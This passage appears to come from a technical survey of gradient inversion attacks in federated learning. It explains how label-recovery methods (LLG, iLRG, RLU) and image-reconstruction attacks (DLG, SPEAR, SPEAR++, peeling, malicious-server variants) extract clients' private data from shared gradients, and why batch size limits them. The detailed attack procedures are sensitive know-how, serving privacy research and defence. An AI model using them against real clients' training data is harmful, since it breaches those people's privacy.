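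They also checked the signs in 1,000 runs on MNIST. No absent class had a negative row sum, but 18% of the sums for classes in the batch were positive. Gat and Sharif (2024), in *Harmful Bias*, nevertheless write that LLG is guaranteed to find every label if none repeats. But if a batch has one image from class 2 with input (1, 2) and one from class 1 with input (9, 0), LLG without auxiliary images returns class 1 twice in the three-class layer, missing class 2. According to Gat and Sharif, several image reconstruction attacks rely on this guarantee when they assume that the labels are known.

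Gat and Sharif's own method, LLBG, uses the bias gradient. This removes the size of the layer's inputs from the calculation and makes the method independent of the activation function. For an untrained network with many classes, they drop p̄ᵢ altogether:

cᵢ ≈ −B × ∂ℓ/∂bᵢ

With 1,000 classes and a batch of 32, one image contributes −0.031 to its class's bias gradient and the formula neglects a probability of about 0.001, so the error is small. The formula would be useless with three classes, because it gives counts of 1, 0 and −1 for the batch of three.

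Ma, Sun and colleagues developed another method, iLRG, in *Instance-wise Batch Label Restoration via Gradients in Federated Learning* (2023). It estimates a typical last-layer input for each class from the gradient, computes the probabilities for that input, and solves a set of linear equations for the number of images in each class. Dividing a class's weight gradient by its bias gradient, as for a single image, gives a simple estimate of the input. In the batch of two, the estimate for class 1 is (5, −2), while the real input is (3, 0). With 1,000 equally probable classes, the estimate would be (3.002, −0.002), because the other image would barely affect class 1's row. If a class has several images, the division gives roughly the average of their inputs.

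Ma, Sun and colleagues report that iLRG identified over 99% of the classes present and over 96% of the image counts per class in most of their tests. It worked with batches of up to 4,096 images and with activations that can be negative.

### Networks that have learned something

After training, p̄ᵢ is no longer close to 1/K. It depends on which images are in the batch and which classes the network confuses with each other. Gat and Sharif allow for part of this by assuming that most of a class's average probability comes from its own images. If the network gives the right answer with an average confidence of vᵢ, then

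∂ℓ/∂bᵢ ≈ −(cᵢ/B)(1 − vᵢ)

This can fail badly if one class dominates the batch. Consider ten images, nine from class 1 and one from class 2, and a network that is right about 80% of the time in the sense that it gives the true class a probability of 0.8:

| True class | Probability of class 1 | Probability of class 2 | Probability of class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
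| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The bias gradient of class 2 is (9 × 0.15 + 0.80 − 1)/10, or 0.115. It is positive even though the batch contains an image of class 2, and the approximation gives a count of about −6.

In *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (Chen and Vikalo, 2024), the solution is to estimate the whole table. Let Sₙⱼ be the average probability that the network gives class j on images from class n. For a single gradient, the method, RLU, uses the equation

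B × ∂ℓ/∂bⱼ = Σₙ≠ⱼ cₙSₙⱼ − cⱼ Σₙ≠ⱼ Sⱼₙ

The first term on the right is the probability that the model assigns to class j for images from other classes. The second is the probability that it assigns to the wrong classes for images from class j. There is one equation per class, and RLU looks for the non-negative counts that add up to B and best fit all the equations. With the table above, the only exact solution is 9, 1 and 0.

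The attacker doesn't know the table for the client's images, so they estimate it from their own labelled images, assuming that the logits for each class follow a normal distribution. Chen and Vikalo used 100 images per class. Using only five lowered accuracy by at most 3.1%, so the attacker needs few images per class, but they still need examples of every class.

Even with a good table, training makes the problem harder. When the network is nearly always right, the entries outside the diagonal approach zero, so the attacker has to solve the equations from a very small gradient, and small differences between the client's images and the attacker's matter more. With a network at 90% training accuracy, RLU recovered 75.6% of labels on SVHN, 83.3% on CIFAR-10 and 72.6% on CIFAR-100. iLRG's figures were 16 to 24 points lower. (One sentence in the paper credits RLU's figures to iLRG, but the comparison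 that follows only makes sense if they are RLU's.) These tests also used ten local epochs, so high training accuracy does not account for all of the errors.

### Labels after several local steps

A client's first local steps make its network more likely to predict the labels it has just seen, so the same label contributes differently to the gradient in a later step. When Wainakh and colleagues attacked the combined gradients of ten batches from an untrained network, accuracy fell to between 55% and 90%. Gat and Sharif acknowledge that their derivation doesn't strictly hold in this setting either, but they found it a useful approximation. It should work best with a small learning rate, because the weights then change little between steps.

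RLU tries to reconstruct the changes. The server has the network from before and after the client's training, so it can estimate the probability table for both. It then guesses the label counts, simulates how training on those labels would change the logits, and compares the predicted final table with the one it estimated from the returned network. If the simulated network predicts a class too rarely, the guess for that class was too low. Chen and Vikalo found five rounds of correction sufficient.

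The simulation needs the average input to the last layer, which RLU estimates by dividing a row of the weight update by the corresponding bias update. In the batch of two, dividing class 3's row by its bias gradient gives (2, 1), exactly the average of the client's inputs. The rows for classes 1 and 2 give (5, −2) and (−1, 4), so the choice of row can change the estimate a lot when there are few classes.

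Chen and Vikalo compared the methods on untrained networks, using one and ten local epochs. Each epoch has one batch in their equations, so ten epochs are ten local steps. The table shows the percentage of labels each method recovered.

| Network, dataset, batch size | Activation | LLG+, 1 epoch | iLRG, 1 epoch | RLU, 1 epoch | LLG+, 10 epochs | iLRG, 10 epochs | RLU, 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
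| LeNet-5, SVHN, 32 | tanh | 6.3 | 100 | 100 | 16.4 | 99.6 | 100 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10, 64 | ReLU | 98.1 | 97.9 | 100 | 87.5 | 71.7 | 94.6 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100, 256 | ReLU | 93.2 | 99.2 | 100 | 94.8 | 90.2 | 98.1 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100, 256 | SELU | 10.4 | 98.2 | 100 | 1.4 | 68.9 | 90.4 |
| ResNet-50, Tiny ImageNet, 256 | ReLU | 93.8 | 99.5 | 100 | 92.1 | 93.7 | 97.6 |

LLG+'s accuracy drops sharply with tanh and SELU because their negative values make the row signs unreliable. RLU's lead is small after one epoch and larger after ten. RLU is also more accurate on uneven data, recovering 96.1% of labels on the most uneven CIFAR-10 split, against 76.6% for LLG+ and 44.9% for iLRG.

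The server must also know how the client trains, including its batch size, learning rate, number of epochs and optimiser. Momentum, for example, carries part of each step over into the next. With a momentum of 0.9 and ten steps, the first batch's gradient has about 6.5 times as much influence on the final update as the last one's. Chen and Vikalo account for this difference in their equations, and RLU still recovered 91.6% of labels on SVHN. iLRG, which assumes ordinary gradient steps, fell to 11.4%. A server that sets the training procedure would normally know these settings, but an outside observer might not.

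Clients can also hide labels by sending less of the gradient. In Wainakh and colleagues' tests on single batches, discarding the smallest 80% of entries made LLG+ less accurate than random guessing for batches of four or more. The trained model's accuracy fell only from 93.3% to 91.9%. The researchers didn't adapt the attack to the missing entries, so these results may overstate the protection.

Soft labels are less well studied. In 2024, Wang, Liang and He wrote that all previous attacks, including those on batches, had been tested only with hard labels. The bias gradient still gives the average label if the attacker knows p̄ᵢ, but with mixup the average doesn't reveal which labels belonged to the same image.

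### How much the labels limit the batch size

As the batch grows, recovering labels gets harder much more slowly than recovering images. With CIFAR-100 data, there are 100 unknown label counts and 100 entries in the last layer's bias gradient, whether the client averages ten images or a thousand. The number of unknown pixel values, however, grows a hundredfold. Larger batches also make each label's contribution to the gradient smaller, so the attacker needs a more precise estimate of the probabilities, but iLRG's results with 4,096 images suggest that this precision is achievable in an untrained network.

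Recovering labels still helps with reconstructing the images. Ma, Sun and colleagues found that supplying their recovered labels to an existing attack raised PSNR by 6 to 7 dB on MNIST and CIFAR-100, which corresponds to a four- to fivefold reduction in squared error. Chen and Vikalo also obtained better reconstructions from batches of nine CIFAR-10 images, though they show only the best batch.

Large batches are hard to reconstruct even with correct labels. At a batch size of 48, Yin and colleagues' method recovers about 99% of labels if no label repeats, but only about 28% of their reconstructions could be matched to the right image. Geiping and colleagues assumed known labels when they attacked a batch of 100 images, and most of the images were still unrecognisable. *Hear No Evil* (2025), which is mainly about malicious servers, describes large batches as a significant limitation for attacks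 by honest servers and attributes this to the averaging of gradients.

Wrong labels can weaken an attack on a well-trained network, especially after many local steps, when even RLU gets about a quarter of the labels wrong. But they can't be the main reason for the limit on batch size, because attacks fail on large batches even when they start with the right labels.

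## Whether a batch's gradient determines its images

An attack may fail on a large batch, even with the right labels, for either of two reasons. Several different batches may produce the same shared gradient, in which case no amount of computing can identify the client's. Or the client's batch may be the only one that produces the gradient, but the search fails to find it. In that second case the client's privacy is still at risk, because a server can keep the gradient for years and try again with a better search.

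### Solving for two images

Suppose the three-class layer is the whole network, so its inputs are the images, which have two pixels each. The batch contains x₁ = (1, 2) from class 2 and x₂ = (3, 0) from class 1, and all weights and biases are zero. As before, dividing class 3's row of the averaged gradient by its bias gradient gives only the mean of the two images, (2, 1).

The rows for the other classes combine the images in different proportions, however. Since every probability is 1/3, an attacker who knows both labels can write rows 3 and 1 as

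½ (⅓ x₁ + ⅓ x₂) = (2/3, 1/3)

½ (⅓ x₁ − ⅔ x₂) = (−5/6, 1/3)

Multiplying both equations by 6 gives x₁ + x₂ = (4, 2) and x₁ − 2x₂ = (−5, 2). Subtracting the second from the first gives 3x₂ = (9, 0), so x₂ = (3, 0) and x₁ = (1, 2). The averaged gradient therefore determines both images exactly, although division failed to recover them because it used only one row at a time.

This stops working if the batch also has an image from class 3, even though no label repeats. Adding the same amount to all three images then leaves the gradient unchanged, because the images' weights in each row are ⅓, ⅓ and −⅔ in some order, which sum to zero. The attacker can therefore find the differences between the images but not the images themselves.

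### Two images with the same label

If x₁ and x₂ both belong to class 2, each row of the gradient weights them equally, so each row is a multiple of x₁ + x₂. The pair (1, 2) and (3, 0) therefore gives the same gradient as two copies of (2, 1), or as (0, 0) and (4, 2). Infinitely many pairs give this gradient, even though it has nine entries and the two images have only four pixel values in total.

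Other weights remove this ambiguity if they give the two images different class probabilities. Suppose the weight from the first pixel to class 3 is ln 2 and the rest are still zero. The probabilities become (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) for x₁ and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) for x₂.

| Class | Row of the weight gradient | Bias gradient | Row divided by bias gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.275, 0.25) | 0.175 | (1.57, 1.43) |
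| 2 | (−1.725, −0.75) | −0.825 | (2.09, 0.91) |
| 3 | (1.45, 0.5) | 0.65 | (2.23, 0.77) |

With zero weights, all three divisions would give (2, 1), but here each gives a different mixture of the two images, and the attacker can separate them. Classes 1 and 2 have the same probability on any image, so twice row 1 plus row 3 is the mean image, (2, 1). The first pixels of the two images therefore add up to 4, and the only such pair that gives class 1 an average probability of 0.175 is 1 and 3. The second pixels add up to 2, and 0.25 times the first image's second pixel plus 0.1 times the second image's is 0.5, so they are 2 and 0.

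The weights have to distinguish these particular images. If both of class 3's weights were ln 2, its logit would depend only on the sum of the two pixels, which is 3 for both images, and the ambiguity would return. Random weights make an exact tie very unlikely, but a near tie is almost as bad. If the single non-zero weight were 0.001, replacing the client's images with two copies of their mean would change no entry of the gradient by more than about 0.0002. The gradient would still determine the images in exact arithmetic, but a little noise would mask so small a difference.

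### Counting weights and pixels

The number of weights in a network limits how large a batch the gradient can determine. Du and colleagues state as a theorem that if the batch has more pixel values than the network has weights, some other batch produces the same gradient.

The proof treats the gradient as a linear function of the pixels near the client's batch. In a linear system with more unknowns than equations, the unknowns can always change in some direction without changing the output, but this isn't always true of a nonlinear system. For example, x₁² + x₂² = 0 is one equation in two unknowns, and its only real solution is (0, 0). Such points are rare, so for a smooth network the theorem is still a good guide to typical batches. The theorem also lets every pixel vary independently, so some of the other batches that produce the same gradient may be noise that an attacker would never mistake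 for photographs.

The standard ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 has about 270,000 weights, and its gradient has one value for each. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, so requiring at least as many gradient values as pixel values limits the batch to roughly 88 images. DLG stopped at eight, so this count can't explain its limit on this network.

The count can also greatly overestimate how many images a gradient determines, because many gradient entries repeat information. The small network in DLG's released code has 93,262 weights, apparently enough for 30 faces. But most of them are in the last layer, whose gradient can supply at most 768 independent values per image once the label is known, one for each of the layer's inputs. The remaining 2,304 values per image must come from the convolutional layers, whose 11,748 gradient entries are enough for at most five images.

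Du and colleagues themselves expect the practical threshold to be much lower than the number of weights, partly because attackers have limited computing power.

### More equations than unknowns

Several batches may fit the same gradient, even if it has many more entries than the batch has pixels. Some equations can repeat others, as happens with two images that have the same label at zero weights. The equations are also non-linear, so they can have several separate solutions, like the inputs 0.5 and 2.51 in the one-pixel model. Chen and Campbell describe the map from a single image to its gradient as "far from being injective in general", meaning that different images can share a gradient.

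Symmetry can also give different images the same gradient. Geiping and colleagues tested a convolutional network whose filters wrap around at the edges of the image, so its output doesn't depend on where an object is. If an image shifts horizontally or vertically, with the pixels that leave one edge returning at the opposite edge, the filters cover the same patches in different places. Each filter's gradient is a sum over all positions, so it doesn't change. A 32×32 image has 1,024 such shifts, all with the same gradient, however many weights the network has. In a batch, each image can shift independently without changing the batch's gradient.

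The reconstruction from this network showed the object broken apart, while an ordinary network gave a fairly good copy of the same image. Ordinary networks pad the edges with zeros, which gives the filters a fixed reference point. Geiping and colleagues therefore call zero-padding a source of privacy risk.

### SPEAR and the zeros that ReLU leaves

The most direct way to show that a gradient determines a batch is to recover the batch exactly. *SPEAR* (Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues, 2024) was the first to do this for more than one image with an honest-but-curious server, meaning one that doesn't alter the model. The attack works on a fully connected layer that feeds a ReLU.

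Let X be the table of the layer's inputs, with one row per image, and let Δ be the table of derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs before the ReLU, with one row per unit and one column per image. The layer's weight gradient is then

G = ΔX

This is the batch version of the outer product for a single image. If the batch is smaller than both the number of units and the number of inputs, the rank of G normally equals the batch size, B. A standard routine can factor G into matrices L and R of the right shapes, with G = LR. But (LQ)(Q⁻¹R) also equals G for any invertible B × B matrix Q, so this structure alone leaves infinitely many candidates for the images.

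ReLU narrows them down. A unit that is off for an image passes back no gradient, so about half the entries of Δ are zero in an untrained network. A wrong Q mixes the columns of Δ and fills in most of the zeros. SPEAR looks for the columns of Q one at a time:

1. Pick B − 1 rows of L at random and find the direction q that gives zero when multiplied by each of them.
2. Compute Lq. If the chosen units were all off for the same image, the result is usually that image's column of Δ, up to scale, and about half its entries are zero. Otherwise it is a mixture with few zeros. Keep q only if there are enough zeros.
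3. Repeat until there are at least B different directions. If there are more, choose the set whose images would switch on the units that have non-zero derivatives.
4. Use the bias gradient to find the scale of each direction, then compute the images as Q⁻¹R.

The attack needs neither labels nor an image prior. It recovered 99 of 100 batches of 20 ImageNet photographs at 720×720 pixels, with a mean PSNR of 125.6 dB, in under three minutes per batch. It also recovered 98 of 100 batches in which all 20 images had the same label. Images from one class still activate different units, so repeated labels don't create the ambiguity that they do in a single layer with zero weights.

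Guessing the rows is difficult because the chance that B − 1 randomly chosen units are all off for a given image is about 1 in 2^(B−1). Dimitrov and colleagues estimate that 16 images take about 180,000 draws. By the same formula, 100 images would take about 3 × 10³⁰. In a layer with 200 units, the attack recovered 99% of batches of 20 images but 63% of batches of 24, because more of the larger batches needed over two billion draws, the attack's limit.

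Their analysis suggests that the gradient still contains the information needed to determine the images. If the batch is much smaller than the layer, suitable rows almost certainly exist, and an exhaustive search would find them. This result assumes that units switch on and off independently, and they could check it exhaustively only for up to 10 images and 40 units.

A second experiment by Dimitrov and colleagues is more persuasive. They ran the attack by Geiping and colleagues on ten batches of 50 images, which gave rough copies at 26.5 dB. They used these copies to guess which units had been off for each image, and SPEAR then recovered all ten batches at 124.5 dB. With batches of 100 images, the combination recovered six of ten, and in the other four it found more than 97 of the 100 directions. The gradients had enough information to recover the exact images, although gradient matching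 had produced only approximate ones.

### Searching for sparse directions

*SPEAR++* (Bakarsky, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) replaces the random guesses with a search for directions q of length 1 that minimise the sum of the absolute values in Lq, which favours results with many zeros. This is a known problem called dictionary learning. The search's running time grows far more slowly with the batch size than SPEAR's does.

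The search starts from a million random directions, so it isn't strictly closed-form recovery. But each direction has only B unknowns, while DLG adjusts every pixel in the batch at once. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 batches recovered almost exactly, with a mean PSNR above 90 dB.

| Units in the first layer | Batch size | Batches recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 65 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 41% |
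| 1,000 | 150 | 0% |
| 4,000 | 150 | 100% |
| 4,000 | 210 | 7% |

The last figure depends on the optimiser, and a different one recovered 77% of the batches of 210 images. By a simple count, the first layer would have enough weights for 1,000 images at the smaller width and 4,000 at the larger. The attack recovered a small fraction of that, but still many times DLG's eight images. Bakarsky and colleagues found that the largest recoverable batch grows slightly more slowly than the layer's width.

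### Subtracting one image at a time

In 2026, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi described a different passive attack in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*. The attack starts with units that are on for only one image in the batch. Dividing such a unit's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives that image exactly, as it would in a batch of one. The attack then subtracts the image's contribution from the whole gradient, which may leave other units with only one remaining image.

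For example, take the images (1, 2) and (3, 0) and two units. Unit A is on only for the first image and unit B is on for both. If all the non-zero derivatives are 1, the gradients are:

| Unit | Weight gradient | Bias gradient | Weight gradient divided by bias gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 1 | (1, 2) |
| B | (4, 2) | 2 | (2, 1) |

Unit A gives the first image. The attacker runs it through the model and calculates that it contributed (1, 2) to unit B's weight gradient and 1 to its bias gradient. Subtracting these leaves a weight gradient of (3, 0) and a bias gradient of 1, so the second image is (3, 0).

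The attacker has to know that (1, 2) is a real image and (2, 1) a mixture, because subtracting a mixture would spoil every later step. They also need the image's label to calculate its contribution. To find out both, they run each candidate through the model with every possible label and compare the predicted bias gradient with the observed one. The two gradients match for a real image with its own label, but generally don't match for a mixture, whichever label is used.

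Subtraction also avoids a geometric limit on earlier attacks. If each image in the batch is treated as a point, a unit can isolate only an image at a corner of the batch, because the boundary between the unit's on and off sides is flat. Once the corner images are subtracted, images that were inside become corners and can be isolated too.

If units switched on at random half the time, the chance of a given unit being on for exactly one of 100 images would be about 1 in 10²⁸, and the attack could never start. In a real network, some units have weights that oppose the average image, so they switch on only for unusual ones. The attack recovers those images first, and in the ImageNet examples they are noticeably dark. In one batch of 256, it recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 images in successive rounds and then stopped, for a total of 61.

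Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi report that the passive attack recovers 94 to 100% of ImageNet batches of up to 128. The figure is the average share of images recovered, not the share of complete batches, and it varies widely between datasets:

| Dataset | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| SVHN | 95.9% | 88.1% | 26.8% |
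| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 72.2% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| MNIST | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

Large colour photographs were easier to recover than handwritten digits, the reverse of DLG's results. The gap between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at 128 images is surprising because their photographs are so similar. This may be because the result depends heavily on whether a few early images start a long chain of recoveries, so an average over a limited number of runs can vary a lot.

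The server in these tests left the model unchanged and used one gradient from one round. But the model was a two-layer network with random weights and 1,000 units in its first layer. The method requires that layer to be fully connected and the loss to be cross-entropy. In a stronger version, the server also adjusts the first layer's biases to control how many images activate each unit. This version recovered 98% of the images in ImageNet batches of 300, but a server that alters the model is no longer "honest-but-curious".

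### Altered models and convolutional networks

Other exact attacks from 2026 rely on a malicious server. In *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the server gives several units in the first layer the same weights but different biases, so their boundaries divide the input space into parallel slices. An algebraic test shows whether a slice contains exactly one record. If it does, the server computes the record and stops dividing that slice. Otherwise, it divides the slice further in later rounds. The attack leaves the architecture unchanged but requires it to begin with a fully connected layer and a ReLU.

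Diana and colleagues designed the attack mainly for tables, where nobody can tell by looking whether a reconstructed row is real. They also point out that SPEAR and SPEAR++ work only when the batch is smaller than the number of input values. A photograph has thousands of input values, but a row in a table may have only a dozen.

Convolutional networks are harder to attack exactly because their fully connected layers come late. Dimitrov and colleagues applied SPEAR to the first fully connected layer of a trained VGG16, using batches of 16 ImageNet photographs. The attack recovered that layer's inputs almost perfectly, with a cosine similarity of 0.984 to the real ones. But it then had to search for images that produce those inputs, and the resulting images had an LPIPS of 0.362. This was better than the 0.562 of ordinary gradient matching, but far from exact.

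*ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem with a server that alters the weights and biases. The attack first recovers the inputs to an existing fully connected layer by division. These inputs often have fewer values than the image has pixels, and the ReLUs before them have set some to zero, so many images could have produced them. The attack then looks among those images for one with a compact description, since most natural images have one. This can work with fewer equations than pixels because the pixels of a natural image are not independent, but the result is an approximation.

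None of these attacks recovers a whole batch of images exactly from the gradient of an unaltered convolutional network. For a ResNet-20 and eight CIFAR images, the gradient has about eleven times as many entries as there are unknown pixel values, but no one has proved whether only one batch produces that gradient.

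## Why the search fails as the batch grows

DLG did recover eight CIFAR images from a single gradient of a ResNet-20. Zhu and colleagues report how many iterations it needed at each batch size:

| Batch size | Iterations | Iterations per image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 270 |
| 2 | 602 | 301 |
| 4 | 1,173 | 293 |
| 8 | 2,711 | 339 |

Images recovered from batches had more stray pixels than those recovered singly, and they sometimes came out in a different order. Zhu and colleagues state that DLG works only for batches of up to eight images and resolutions up to 64×64. They say larger batches are harder to recover because there are "more variables to solve".

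Reconstructing eight images took ten times as many iterations as reconstructing one. If that trend continued, 16 images would take about 5,800 iterations and 100 images about 45,000, which is feasible for an attacker who can work offline. A slower search therefore can't explain the limit at eight images, so something must be preventing the search from converging at all.

Some searches may have failed only because they were stopped too early. The general settings in "Deep Leakage from Gradients" allow 1,200 iterations for images, fewer than half of what the batch of eight needed, so anyone who repeated that experiment with those settings would see it fail.

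When a longer run also fails, the final distance D helps show why. If D ends well above zero, the search got stuck. If D is close to zero but the images are wrong, more than one batch produces the same gradient, at least to the precision of the search.

### The number of orderings

Zhu and colleagues first updated all the dummy images at every step and found that the search converged too slowly. They thought the optimiser had trouble settling on a direction because a batch of N images has N! possible orderings, which is 2 for two images and 40,320 for eight.

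To help the search converge on a batch, Deep Leakage from Gradients updates one dummy image and its label at a time, in rotation. With eight images, the first step changes image 1, the second changes image 2, and the ninth returns to image 1. The paper reports "fast and stable convergence" with this change but gives no iteration counts for the original version, so the size of the improvement is unknown. It presents the update as a plain gradient step and doesn't explain how the rotation was combined with L-BFGS, whose stored pairs of steps and gradient changes would describe a different image at each turn.

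The second reviewer of the paper by Zhu and colleagues asked why the order of the images in a batch should matter, since every ordering produces the same loss. The objection is correct, because all 40,320 orderings of the right eight images match the shared gradient perfectly and the optimiser only needs to reach one of them.

Interchangeable images can slow the search. Suppose the client trains the one-pixel model on the inputs 0 and 2, both with label 1. The averaged weight gradient is −0.119 and the averaged bias gradient is −0.310. Only the input pairs (0, 2) and (2, 0) produce both gradients. If the attacker starts both dummy inputs at 0 and updates them together, they have the same slope at every step, so they stay equal. They stop at 0.48, where the gradient mismatch D is 0.0094. Moving one input up and the other down would reduce D, but the slope there is zero, so the search doesn't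 move them.

A small difference between the inputs lets them escape, though slowly. With a step size of 1, a small gap near that point grows by about 2.5% per step and takes 29 steps to double. Updating the inputs in turn creates such a gap even when they start out identical, because the first input moves to 0.107 before the second moves to 0.091. A real attack starts with a gap because two images of random noise are never nearly equal.

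Rotation may also have helped by reducing the computation in each step. When only one dummy image changes, the attacker can reuse the other images' gradients from earlier steps and recompute just one, so a step takes about as much computation as in an attack on a single image. If each iteration in the table changed one image, the last column gives the number of updates per image, which rises by only a quarter from a batch of one to a batch of eight.

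### Known labels and repeated labels

If the attacker knows the labels and they are all different, the order of the images is unambiguous. If the first dummy image has the label "cat" and the second "dog", swapping the pictures but not their labels changes the gradient. Geiping and colleagues set up their tests on small batches this way, skipping any image whose label was already in the batch.

Quality still fell sharply as the batch grew. With five local steps in both cases, the attack averaged 25.05 dB on one CIFAR-10 image and 16.58 dB on batches of eight, which is about seven times the squared error. The number of possible orderings can't explain that drop, because the labels had already fixed the order.

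Repeated labels cause a more serious problem than a wrong order. *Towards General Deep Leakage in Federated Learning* reports that images with the same label are reconstructed as a fusion of that class's images, and that a single wrong label in the batch makes image recovery fail.

Guo and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between one image's gradient and the gradient of its whole batch. It was −0.03 when the image's label was unique, 0.74 when two images shared the label, 0.90 for three and 0.95 for four. In the last case, each of the four images' gradients had a similarity of at least 0.945 to the batch gradient. A dummy batch made of four copies of one image would therefore nearly match the direction of the real batch's gradient, and a search that matches directions would get little indication that the copies are wrong.

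The number of classes can matter more than the number of images. Du and colleagues attacked batches of four CIFAR-10 images and batches of eight CIFAR-100 images, and the larger batches gave better reconstructions, with an LPIPS of 0.005 against 0.019 (lower is better). If all classes are equally common, a batch of four from ten classes has a repeated label about half the time, while a batch of eight from 100 classes has one about a quarter of the time. The datasets differ in other ways too, but their photographs are very similar.

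### One error signal for the whole batch

The slope that moves dummy image k is

∂D/∂x′ₖ = (2/B) (∂g′ₖ/∂x′ₖ)ᵀ (g′ − g)

where g′ₖ is the gradient of that image alone. The last factor, the mismatch between the two averaged gradients, is the same for every image in the batch. It measures the error of the batch as a whole and doesn't identify which image is wrong.

In the two-input example, suppose the first dummy input is already correct at 0, while the second is at 1 and should be at 2. With a step size of 1, the second input moves up by 0.014, as it should, but the first also moves up by 0.011, away from its correct value. It has to return to 0 later, once the second input has improved.

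In images, such errors appear as content in the wrong picture. Yin and colleagues got noisy results when they matched the gradient of eight ImageNet photographs without an image prior, and they observed that features "leak among images within the batch". Gong and colleagues describe the same problem, saying that the images' contributions to the gradient become entangled as the batch grows, which makes the optimisation landscape more complex.

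The search can still separate the images when they share a signal, as DLG eventually did with batches of eight. In a ResNet-20, the mismatch has about 270,000 entries, and it affects each image through that image's own matrix of second derivatives. If those matrices differ enough, the pulls on the correct images cancel out over many steps.

The problem gets worse when the images' gradients are alike, because two images can then exchange content with little effect on D. Images with the same label tend to have similar gradients, and Guo and colleagues found that the gradients of different images also become more similar after training. Training therefore makes a batch harder to reconstruct in a way that doesn't apply to a single image.

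Averaging also flattens D. The factor 1/B reduces the slope for each image, and near the solution the curvature is proportional to 1/B², so it is 64 times smaller for eight images than for one. This flattening can trigger PyTorch's fixed thresholds, as small gradients do in trained networks, but an attacker can correct for it by multiplying D by B².

### More pixels and more places to get stuck

Eight CIFAR images have 24,576 unknown pixel values, and eight ImageNet photographs at 224×224 have 1.2 million. Each added image also brings its own false minima to D, where the search can get stuck. Without these minima, more unknowns wouldn't necessarily make the search fail, since a function shaped like a round bowl is easy to descend even in a million dimensions.

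Suppose each image independently has a 90% chance of reaching the right solution, and one failure ruins the whole batch. Then a run on eight images succeeds 43% of the time, and a run on 48 images succeeds 0.6% of the time. On average, the attacker would need two or three runs for eight images, more than 150 for 48, and almost 38,000 for 100. This growth would look like a hard limit on batch size, even though each image fails only 10% of the time.

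In practice, the failures are partial. Du and colleagues counted a CIFAR-10 image as recovered if its reconstruction had a PSNR above 18 dB and an LPIPS below 0.1. The table shows their results for gradient matching with an image prior. The third column is the share of images recovered multiplied by the batch size. The last column is the chance of recovering the most exposed image when the search is allowed ten starts.

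| Batch size | Share of images recovered | Images recovered per batch | Most exposed image recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 3.4 | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 3.5 | 99% |
| 15 | 15% | 2.3 | 84% |
| 20 | 4% | 0.8 | 48% |
| 50 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The number of images recovered per batch, in the third column, falls from 3.5 for batches of ten to less than one for batches of 20. It would level off if extra images only diluted the results, so each added image makes the others harder to recover. Repeated labels must cause part of the decline, since 20 images from ten classes can't all have different labels. The threshold also makes the decline look steeper, because an image that just misses it counts as a complete failure.

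Du and colleagues found that, at a batch size of ten, the attack missed two thirds of the images but almost always recovered the most exposed one. This seems to contradict their claim that a batch's images typically come out about equally well, which is their reason for treating the average score as a fair measure.

A theorem by Guo and colleagues gives an upper bound on the reconstruction error that increases with the square root of the number of pixel values in the batch. Their conclusion that larger batches give worse reconstructions doesn't follow from this, because the bound is on the length of the error vector over all pixels of all images, which grows at that rate even if the typical pixel error stays the same. For example, an error of 0.1 in every pixel value gives a length of 5.5 for one CIFAR image and 15.7 for eight.

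The theorem also assumes that the objective is strongly convex, which would give it exactly one minimum. But if two images share a label, swapping them gives a second minimum. The decline Guo and colleagues measured is much better evidence than the theorem.

### The cost of a step

L-BFGS with DLG's settings stores 100 pairs of vectors, each as long as the list of unknowns. Leaving out the labels, and using four bytes per number, the memory needed is:

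| Batch | Pixel values | Numbers stored | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 CIFAR images | 24,576 | 4.9 million | 20 MB |
| 8 ImageNet images | 1,204,224 | 241 million | 963 MB |
| 48 ImageNet images | 7,225,344 | 1.4 billion | 5.8 GB |

Hardware available in 2019 could supply all of this memory, and 20 MB is trivial. An attacker who runs short of memory can keep ten pairs instead of 100, or switch to Adam, which stores two numbers per pixel value and needs about 10 MB for the eight ImageNet images. Optimiser memory therefore can't be why DLG stopped at eight small images.

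Recording the network's operations takes more memory because the attacker has to backpropagate through them a second time. This record grows with the batch if the attacker updates all the images at once. Yin and colleagues ran their largest test, a batch of 48 photographs, on a 32 GB graphics card, and used 20,000 iterations for each batch. The cost of computing limits what researchers have tried at high resolution, but a larger budget would raise that limit.

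Differences in running time could also make later comparisons unfair to DLG. *Auditing Privacy Defenses in Federated Learning via Generative Gradient Leakage* (2022) ran L-BFGS attacks for 1,200 iterations on ImageNet and Adam attacks for 24,000. If each L-BFGS iteration is a call that makes up to 20 updates, both kinds of attack could make the same number of updates, but if it is a single update, DLG had only a twentieth as many. The same paper notes that the results of several existing attacks vary greatly with the random seed, so a single run is weak evidence about either optimiser.

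### Eight photographs from ImageNet

In Yin and colleagues' test on a trained ResNet-50, DLG recovered effectively nothing from batches of eight ImageNet photographs. Its reconstructions scored 10.25 dB, against 9.96 dB for random noise, and their LPIPS was 1.319, against 1.351 for noise.

DLG would probably have failed on one photograph too, so the batch size alone doesn't explain this failure. Yin and colleagues explain that the joint search for images and labels struggles to converge on ImageNet, and that Geiping and colleagues had seen this with a single image. The network was also trained, and much deeper than the one in DLG's released code.

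Their tests of their own attack, GradInversion, say more about why batches are hard. They added its parts one at a time and recorded how closely the final images matched the client's gradient:

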